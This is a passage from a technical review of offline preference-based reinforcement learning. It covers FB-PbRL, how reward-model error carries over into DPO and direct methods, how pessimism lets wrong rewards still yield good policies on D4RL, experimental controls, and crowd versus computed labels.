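A new reward function therefore needs only a new $z$, and the policy takes the action with the highest $Q$.

The obvious way to use preferences is to fit an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward network and calculate $z_r$ from its predictions. On two tasks with a two-legged walking robot, this led to much lower returns than using the true rewards. A plot of predicted against true rewards shows that the predictions clustered near the middle of their range, so the network hardly distinguished very good states from very bad ones. The predictions were therefore already poor before any policy exploited them, although the article calls the problem over-optimisation.

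Segment length may be part of the explanation. With 200-step segments, an average reward difference of 0.015 per step is enough for the model to predict a preference with 95% probability, so it can fit the labels with almost flat rewards. Flatness alone would not change which policy is best, but if the predictions are a large constant plus small differences, the constant dominates $z_r$, and errors in $F$ can outweigh the part that identifies the task.

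FB-PbRL instead searches for $z$ directly. Let $\bar B(\sigma)$ be the average of $B$ over a segment. The basic loss is

$$-\log \Phi\big(z^\top[\bar B(\sigma^+) - \bar B(\sigma^-)]\big).$$

With $B$ fixed, this is a convex problem with a few hundred unknowns, so it has no poor local minima. A second stage continues to train $F$ and $B$ together with $z$, because general-purpose features may separate good and bad behaviour poorly.

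The formula is the Bradley–Terry loss for the linear reward $\hat r(s,a) = z^\top B(s,a)$, up to a scale, so the method still learns a reward model, although the article describes it as learning without one. Unlike in usual reward learning, the archive determines the features, and the labels only have to determine their weights.

The table shows average returns after training on 2,000 computed labels. The maximum return is about 1,000. OPRL and LiRE fit ordinary reward models. "FB with reward model" combines the same pretraining with an ordinary reward network.

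| Robot | OPPO | OPRL | LiRE | FB with reward model | FB-PbRL, search only | FB-PbRL, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running | 251 | 276 | 313 | 537 | 424 | 622 |
| Walking | 247 | 254 | 233 | 601 | 533 | 763 |
| Four-legged | 569 | 631 | 379 | 714 | 663 | 847 |
| Point in a maze | 24 | 337 | 102 | not tested | 69 | 571 |

On the running and walking robots, the version with an ordinary reward network achieves about 70% of FB-PbRL's lead over the best of the three earlier methods, so most of the improvement there must come from the pretraining and the way of training the policy. The archives consist of exploratory behaviour, so a learner that stays close to its recordings has little good behaviour to copy.

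FB-PbRL also used labels efficiently. Cutting the comparisons from 2,000 to 200 lowered the four-legged robot's returns by only about 10%. But pretraining can't make up for places that the archive rarely covers. In the maze, FB-PbRL scored 927 for a goal in the top left room, where episodes start, and 6 for one in the bottom right. Results with human labels were less clear. FB-PbRL beat DPPO, another method without a reward model, on one of two pen-turning datasets and lost to it on the other. On a button-pressing task, FB-PbRL scored 71.2 and LiRE scored 70.0.

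### Where the error goes

FB-PbRL's guarantee confirms that the reward error is still there. Its proof limits the value gap by

$$\frac{2\max_{s,a}|\hat r(s,a)-r(s,a)|}{1-\gamma} + \varepsilon_{\text{FB}},$$

where $\varepsilon_{\text{FB}}$ is the error left by pretraining. The first term is the same uniform bound that applies to an ordinary reward model. To make it small, the comparisons must differ in every direction of the feature space, including directions that matter only for bad policies. More labels don't reduce $\varepsilon_{\text{FB}}$.

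DPO moves the error into the policy even more directly. If the reward model and the policy can both take any form, each set of reward differences corresponds to exactly one policy, so minimising the Bradley–Terry loss over policies gives the same result as fitting a reward model and optimising it exactly under the KL penalty. A misleading comparison therefore harms the policy equally with either method. This is consistent with the finding that language models trained directly on preferences also over-optimise.

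Learning a reward model first differs from using DPO when the reward model and the policy are restricted in form. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika et al., 2024) compares the two methods when rewards and log-probabilities are linear in known features. With exact optimisation, the reward-model method's error depends on the number of reward features, while DPO's depends on the number of policy features. The reward-model method therefore has the better guarantee when the reward needs fewer features than the policy. For example, a delivery robot's reward may depend on five quantities, such as delay and damage, while its policy needs a different response at each of 500 junctions. The reward-model method then has to estimate five weights from the comparisons, instead of the 500 that DPO would.

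DPO has the better guarantee when no candidate reward function matches the true one but the policy class contains a good policy. Training with a learned reward model then leaves a constant extra error however many labels are collected, whereas DPO's gap can still shrink if $\beta$ is tuned suitably. An example is a task where people's reasons for liking an answer are complicated but "answer briefly" is nearly always the best policy.

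In sequential control, having an archive of recordings is usually a reason to keep some form of reward model, because the policy can then learn how to reach the goal from the recordings, and the comparisons only have to identify the goal. With CPL's preference loss, the policy would have to learn both from the judged segments.

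## What benchmark results say about the reward model

In most experiments on offline preference-based learning, researchers judge a reward model by the true return of a policy trained on its predictions. A high return means the policy is good, but the predicted rewards may have contributed little to it. If the recordings mostly show good behaviour, a cautious learner that stays close to that behaviour can do well with almost any reward function.

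### Constant rewards on standard datasets

Shin and colleagues tested how much offline learning on 17 D4RL datasets depends on the rewards. They replaced every reward with 0 or the dataset's average reward and ran standard offline learners. The table gives raw scores for advantage-weighted regression (AWR), which imitates the recorded actions and gives more weight to those that turned out better than expected. "Replay" recordings come from the whole training run of a medium policy.

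| Dataset | True reward | Average reward | Zero reward | Random policy | Loss, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring-road traffic, random | −42.5 | −42.9 | −44.3 | −166.2 | 0.3 |
| Merging traffic, random | 160.3 | 85.2 | 85.6 | 117.0 | 57.7 |
| Small maze | 104.4 | 56.5 | 55.0 | 49.5 | 87.3 |
| Medium maze | 134.6 | 30.5 | 34.5 | 44.8 | 86.3 |
| Running robot, random | 11.0 | −49.4 | −48.3 | −285.8 | 20.0 |
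| Running robot, replay | 4138.2 | 3934.7 | 3830.2 | −285.8 | 4.6 |
| Running robot, medium | 4096.0 | 3984.4 | 3898.3 | −285.8 | 2.5 |
| Running robot, medium and expert | 669.9 | 401.7 | 560.5 | −285.8 | 11.4 |
| Running robot, expert | 467.8 | 511.1 | 493.1 | −285.8 | 0.0 |
| Hopping robot, random | 123.3 | 129.8 | 29.1 | 18.3 | 0.0 |
| Hopping robot, replay | 1045.6 | 1127.4 | 954.6 | 18.3 | 0.0 |
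| Hopping robot, medium | 1152.1 | 1192.8 | 963.6 | 18.3 | 0.0 |
| Hopping robot, medium and expert | 623.0 | 615.8 | 587.3 | 18.3 | 1.2 |
| Hopping robot, expert | 571.7 | 617.2 | 427.6 | 18.3 | 0.0 |
| Kitchen robot, complete | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 25.0 |
| Kitchen robot, mixed | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 16.7 |
| Kitchen robot, partial | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The last column measures the loss from having no reward information,

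$$\frac{\max(\text{true} - \text{best alternative},\, 0)}{\text{true} - \text{worst alternative}},$$

where the alternatives are the average reward, the zero reward and a random policy. Shin and colleagues kept the five datasets with a loss of 20% or more: merging traffic, the two mazes, the running robot's random recordings and the complete kitchen task. These are the five tasks on which they compared ways of choosing questions.

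On the other datasets, a good score is weak evidence that the reward model is accurate. For example, with randomly chosen comparisons on the running robot's medium recordings, the learned reward gave a score of 102.2, where 100 is the score with the true reward and 0 is the score of a random policy. Giving every transition the average reward instead gave 97.5.

When every reward is zero, no action turns out better than expected, so AWR gives every recorded action the same weight and becomes plain imitation.

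The audit has some weaknesses. With true rewards, AWR scored 4,096 on the running robot's medium recordings but only 468 on the expert ones, so the learner was failing on the expert data, and the equal scores there do not show that a constant reward is enough to learn expert running. The kitchen results are also hard to check, because the complete and partial tasks have identical printed scores but losses of 25% and 0%, and the mixed task has a loss of 16.7% where the formula gives 0.

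### How pessimism can make up for a wrong reward

Wrong rewards can even produce better policies than imitation does. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 policies with five offline learners, using the true reward and three wrong ones: zero everywhere, a random number between 0 and 1 for each transition, and the negative of the true reward. On several datasets of the hopping robot, a pessimistic learner called ATAC did better with wrong rewards than both imitation and the policy that collected the data. The robot also stayed upright for longer, although none of the wrong rewards encouraged it to.

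Their explanation has two parts. The first is that pessimism keeps the policy inside the data. Suppose the learner trains on a wrong reward $\tilde r$ with values between −1 and 1, and its pessimism acts as a penalty $\lambda$ for each step to a state-action pair that the recordings lack. Let $\tilde J(\pi)$ be the return of a policy in the wrong reward and $C(\pi)$ its expected discounted number of steps outside the data. The learner maximises $\tilde J(\pi) - \lambda C(\pi)$. If the optimal policy $\pi^*$ stays inside the data, then $C(\pi^*) = 0$. The learned policy scores at least as high as $\pi^*$, so

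$$\lambda\, C(\hat\pi) \le \tilde J(\hat\pi) - \tilde J(\pi^*) \le \frac{2}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 1{,}000$, the learned policy spends at most 0.2 discounted steps outside the data, whichever wrong reward it was trained on. Li and colleagues call this tendency to stay within the data the *survival instinct*. The effect is long-term because the policy also avoids recorded actions that lead to states the data doesn't cover.

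The second part is how people collect data. A recording ends when the hopping robot falls, so the robot can stay within the data for a long time only if it keeps hopping, which is also most of what the true reward measures. In the robot's medium recordings, a trajectory's score is almost proportional to its length.

Li and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid world where the true reward is +1 for reaching a key and −1 for touching lava. Recordings that touched the lava stopped early, while those that reached the key could stay there forever. Imitation failed because it copied the recorded mistakes. A pessimistic planner reached the key with each of three wrong rewards, because every other route eventually led beyond what the data covered.

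In their experiments with hopping and walking robots, Li and colleagues removed the transitions that end an episode before training on wrong rewards. A critic normally gives a value of 0 to whatever follows such a transition. Under the reversed reward, which penalizes forward movement at every step, falling over would therefore look like a way to avoid further penalties. With these transitions removed, falling instead leads to states outside the data.

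### The formal conditions, and when they fail

The theory treats the pessimistic learner as if it were solving a constrained problem: maximise $\tilde J(\pi)$ subject to $C(\pi) \le 0$. A policy solves this problem up to $\delta$ if its wrong return is within $\delta$ of the best possible and $C(\pi) \le \delta$. Li and colleagues call a dataset $1/\varepsilon$-positively biased for a class of reward functions if, for every reward in the class and every $\delta \ge 0$, all such policies satisfy

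$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) \le \varepsilon + O(\delta).$$

A learner trained on any reward in the class then has a value gap of about $\varepsilon$ if the data covers the optimal policy, the learner is pessimistic enough, and some technical regularity conditions hold. The remaining error shrinks with more pessimism and more data. The proof covers ATAC and several other learners with explicit pessimism. IQL and CQL are not listed, though both sometimes did well with wrong rewards in the experiments.

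The clearest example of positive bias is a dataset recorded from a deterministic optimal policy, because an agent can stay within the data only by acting optimally. A dataset can also be positively biased if its longer trajectories are closer to optimal, even when most of the recorded behaviour is poor.

The bias disappears if there are many ways to stay inside the data and some of them are bad. The simulated running robot never ends an episode early, so all its recordings have 1,000 steps. Outside the expert data, wrong rewards there mostly did no better than imitation. On the mixed medium and expert recordings, where trajectories range from useless to nearly perfect, scores fell as the reward became more wrong. Wrong rewards also generally did worse than the true reward on the replay data for the hopping and walking robots. (Shin and colleagues found no loss on the hopping replay data,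 so their audit may have missed a dataset where a stronger learner does need the reward.)

A few bad recorded actions are enough to remove the bias. In the earlier two-action example, the bad action makes up 1% of the data. Because it appears in the data, a learner with the reversed reward can choose it every time, while imitation would choose it only 1% of the time.

The recordings can also be biased against what people want. If every recorded driver speeds, a policy that stays inside the data will speed too, and Li and colleagues warn that even a correct reward cannot fix this. They also conclude that collecting more varied data can hurt when the reward is unreliable, contrary to the usual advice, which assumes a correct reward.

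To compare datasets, they propose an estimate of the bias,

$$\frac{J_{\text{best}}}{\max\{J_{\text{best}} - J_{\text{worst}},\, 0\}},$$

where $J_{\text{best}}$ is an estimate of the best possible return and $J_{\text{worst}}$ is the lowest true return that a learner obtains with the three wrong rewards. If these are 100 and 80, the estimate is 5. With ATAC, it was infinite for the expert recordings of the hopping and walking robots.

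### Loose bounds are not false bounds

A reward of zero everywhere can be wrong by as much as 1 at every step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the uniform bound from the error analysis, $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, then allows a value gap of 200, twice the largest possible return. A policy trained with this reward can still hop well without contradicting the bound, because the bound covers every task and dataset with that reward error, including those where bad behaviour is well recorded.

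Adding a fact about the data gives a tighter bound. Suppose the learner maximises predicted return among the policies that stay inside the data, a set $\Pi_D$ that includes the optimal policy. Then

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le \min\Big\{\frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma},\; J(\pi^*) - \min_{\pi \in \Pi_D} J(\pi)\Big\}.$$

The second quantity does not depend on the reward model. If policies in $\Pi_D$ have true returns between 90 and 95, the gap is at most 5 for any reward function. At $\varepsilon = 0.2$ the first quantity is 40, so the reward model's accuracy adds nothing to the guarantee. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$ the first quantity is 2, which lowers the bound from 5 to 2.

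Benchmarks with positively biased data therefore can't show that reward errors are harmless on other kinds of data. In the example of the two operators who never mix their habits, policies that use only recorded state-action pairs have returns ranging from 0 to 2. Restricting a policy to those pairs doesn't protect against reward errors in this case, and the impossibility result still holds.

### Controls for an informative experiment

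An experiment on a reward model should repeat the policy training with other rewards. Training with the true reward shows what the learner can achieve on the dataset, and training with zero rewards shows what it achieves without information about the goal. Random rewards add noise, but they also have a positive mean, which can favour longer episodes. Reversing the reward tests whether training on the dataset can still produce a good policy when the goal is misleading. A comparison with plain imitation separates the effect of copying the data from the long-term effect of pessimism.

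Some of these controls are equivalent. With zero rewards, the ideal Q-values and state values in IQL are all zero, so IQL weights every recorded action equally and becomes imitation learning, as does AWR.

Choi and colleagues ran the first four controls on their robot-arm datasets, using IQL. On the eight tasks where they compared LiRE with other methods, the average success rate was 86.1% with the true reward, 10.3% with zero rewards, 9.4% with random rewards and 0.3% with the reversed reward. On three further datasets, which include expert recordings, none of the wrong rewards gave a success rate above 5%. A high score on these datasets therefore requires real information about the reward.

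The controls also give a better scale for reporting results,

$$\frac{\text{score with learned reward} - \text{score with zero reward}}{\text{score with true reward} - \text{score with zero reward}}.$$

With 500 labels, the policy trained on the ordinary reward network succeeded in 40.4% of attempts, which is 40% of the useful range. LiRE with 1,000 labels reached 96%. For the running robot's medium recordings in the first table, the useful range is so small that ordinary variation between runs could produce almost any percentage.

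A policy trained on a learned reward can outperform one trained on the true reward. On a task where the arm presses a button behind a wall, the success rate was 56.3% with the true reward and 81.5% with the rewards LiRE predicted after training on 1,000 labels. A learned reward can be easier to train on than the true one, so a higher score does not necessarily mean smaller reward errors.

Researchers comparing methods should also train the reward models for equally long. When Choi and colleagues increased the number of passes over the labels from 300 to 5,000, the ordinary network's average success rate rose from 40.4% to 56.7%. The average for ranked lists with the usual Bradley–Terry formula rose from 45.9% to 74.6%. These gains are as large as many of the differences between published methods.

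Recent papers use these controls unevenly. *OPRIDE* (2026) reports results for zero, random and reversed rewards on seven robot-arm tasks. The average scores are 36.7, 36.2 and 17.8, while its own method averages 60.2 with ten comparisons. The table omits results for the true reward, so readers can't tell how much room for improvement remains. On a football task, the reversed reward scores 44.0 and the full method 45.4, so that task is almost useless for judging a reward model.

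Without the zero-reward control, the main comparison of methods in *OPRIDE* would show only that some reward models did better than others. On the block-pushing task, zero rewards scored 57.5, while the four rival methods scored between 1.8 and 30.7. For those methods, learning rewards from ten preference comparisons therefore gave much worse policies than using no preferences.

*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) avoids D4RL for most of its tests because of the survival instinct, and uses exploratory recordings instead. Its main tables include a baseline that has the same pretraining and uses true rewards but skips the second training stage. On the four-legged robot, this baseline averages 561.7 and FB-PbRL averages 826.3. Comparisons can't contain more information about the true reward than the reward itself, so FB-PbRL's lead must come largely from the second stage.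 On two tasks, the paper also reports results without the preference loss, which is its nearest equivalent to testing an uninformative reward.

A useful further control would be a reward model trained on shuffled preference labels. Its predictions would have roughly the same scale and smoothness as the real model's but no information about what people want, whereas zero rewards differ from a learned reward in all three ways.

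### Labels from a program and labels from people

*Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) compared computed labels with labels from about 100 paid crowd workers, none of whom had experience in reinforcement learning or robotics. The project produced 30 labelled datasets covering more than 15 million steps. The 2,000-label results that LEASE used for comparison match the scores in *Uni-RLHF*.

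The workers read a description of the task and saw five examples that the researchers had labelled and explained. The researchers also mixed in some pairs with known answers and discarded labels from workers who got too many of those pairs wrong. In a test on a left-turn driving task, the examples and the filter each improved accuracy, and workers agreed with the researchers on 98% of answers when both were used. These labels are therefore cleaner than one would expect from unsupervised crowd work, and the filter is more likely to keep workers who share the researchers' view of the task.

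The next table compares policies trained on the true reward, on computed labels and on crowd workers' labels. The reward network is the same ordinary one for both kinds of labels. The averages cover nine locomotion datasets, six mazes with a four-legged robot and nine robot-hand datasets.

| Offline learner | Tasks | True reward | Computed labels | Crowd labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | Locomotion | 81.6 | 73.7 | 73.3 |
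| IQL | Mazes | 57.2 | 58.9 | 55.9 |
| IQL | Robot hand | 59.4 | 53.5 | 49.3 |
| CQL | Locomotion | 78.3 | 50.9 | 50.1 |
| CQL | Mazes | 50.7 | 29.3 | 37.1 |
| CQL | Robot hand | 2.1 | 42.4 | 40.2 |
| TD3BC | Locomotion | 76.5 | 74.8 | 51.9 |
| TD3BC | Mazes | 19.3 | 28.4 | 23.8 |
| TD3BC | Robot hand | 14.2 | 2.6 | 1.8 |

With IQL and CQL, the source of the labels usually mattered less than the choice of learner. The largest drop with crowd labels was for TD3BC on locomotion. But the labels were not the only cause, because a transformer reward model trained on crowd labels averaged 71.8 there. (TD3BC's true-reward scores for the walking robot are identical to IQL's, including the standard deviations, so one set is probably a copying error.)

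A policy's score can be a misleading measure of its reward model's accuracy. On the expert pen-turning recordings for the robot hand, CQL scored −1.4 with the true reward, 138.3 with rewards learned from computed labels and 121.1 with rewards learned from crowd labels. The learned rewards cannot be more accurate than the true reward, which defines the score. They probably worked better because the reward network's output lies between −1 and 1. Smaller rewards make CQL's fixed penalty relatively stronger, so the policy stays closer to the expert recordings. Training CQL with zero rewards or shuffled labels could test this explanation.

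Shin and colleagues audited six of the nine locomotion datasets and selected none of them. The data might partly explain why computed and crowd labels lead to similar scores on those datasets. The audit did not include the ant mazes, the robot hand or the walking robot.

Yuan and colleagues report higher scores with crowd labels than with computed labels in each of five Atari games. Three of the differences are tiny compared with the variation across three runs. The clearest difference was in Breakout, where agents scored 33.5 with crowd labels, 3.0 with computed labels and 79.9 with the true reward.

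Policies trained on crowd labels averaged a 71% success rate on three driving tasks, compared with 63% for computed labels and 70% for a reward that the researchers designed by hand. The hand-designed reward combined eight terms, including progress, collisions and lane changes, but the test counted only successful trips. It is therefore not the "true" reward for this test, and people may have judged the drives by something closer to success. On D4RL, by contrast, a reward model that predicts people's preferences perfectly will look inaccurate if they care about smooth movement and the benchmark scores only speed.

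### Which measurements track the value gap

Researchers could also evaluate the reward model directly, for example by its accuracy on held-out labels or its correlation with the true reward. Yuan and colleagues report high, stable label accuracy and a strong correlation on four locomotion datasets, but their policy scores show why neither measurement is enough. The following results use crowd labels on the hopping robot's replay recordings.

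| Offline learner | Ordinary network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| IQL | 87.1 | 22.7 |
| CQL | 1.8 | 53.0 |
| TD3BC | 25.8 | 41.4 |

IQL did far better with the ordinary network, and CQL did far better with the transformer. A measurement of the reward model alone ranks the two networks the same way for every learner, so it must be wrong for at least one of these two. The averages come from only three runs, but the differences for IQL and CQL are several times their standard deviations.

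Some evidence suggests that correlation is useful when the learner stays the same. On the box-closing task, Choi and colleagues found that using ranked lists instead of independent pairs raised both the correlation between predicted and true rewards and the policies' success rates. The nearly flat predictions and low returns on two walking tasks in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* fit this pattern. But these are only a few tasks, and Choi and colleagues measured the correlation on the segments they had used for training, so the results don't establish how closely correlation tracks the value gap.

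In theory, a high correlation can go with a large gap. In the earlier over-optimisation example, the model predicts the rewards of the best action A and the useless action C correctly but overestimates the reward of the mediocre action B. The correlation between predicted and true reward across the data is 0.93, but a learner that maximises the predicted return always picks B and loses 3 out of 8. Conversely, a reward model that has learned advantages may correlate poorly with the true reward and still lead to the optimal policy.

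The difference between predicted and true return comes closer to the error analysis, because overvaluation of the learned policy is one of the three parts of the value gap. For preference-based rewards, the arbitrary constant has to be removed first. Subtracting the returns of the behaviour policy $b$ solves this when episodes can't end early:

$$\big[\hat J(\hat\pi) - \hat J(b)\big] - \big[J(\hat\pi) - J(b)\big].$$

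In the three-action example, this excess rises from 1.3 at $\beta = 2$ to 3.3 at $\beta = 6$ and 4.4 at $\beta = 20$. Over the same settings, the value gap falls from 4.2 to 2.4 and then rises to 2.9, so the policy first improves and then gets worse. The excess is therefore more useful for detecting that the policy exploits reward errors than for choosing when to stop. Measuring it requires running the policy and knowing the true reward, which is possible in a benchmark but not in a real offline application.

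Of these measurements, only accuracy on held-out comparisons requires neither the true reward nor new interaction with the environment. It is more useful if the test includes enough pairs of good segments. Suppose each recorded segment in the example repeats a single action. The model then correctly ranks 94% of random pairs with different actions, because most of them compare C with something better. But it misranks every pair of A and B, and those comparisons determine which policy the learner chooses.
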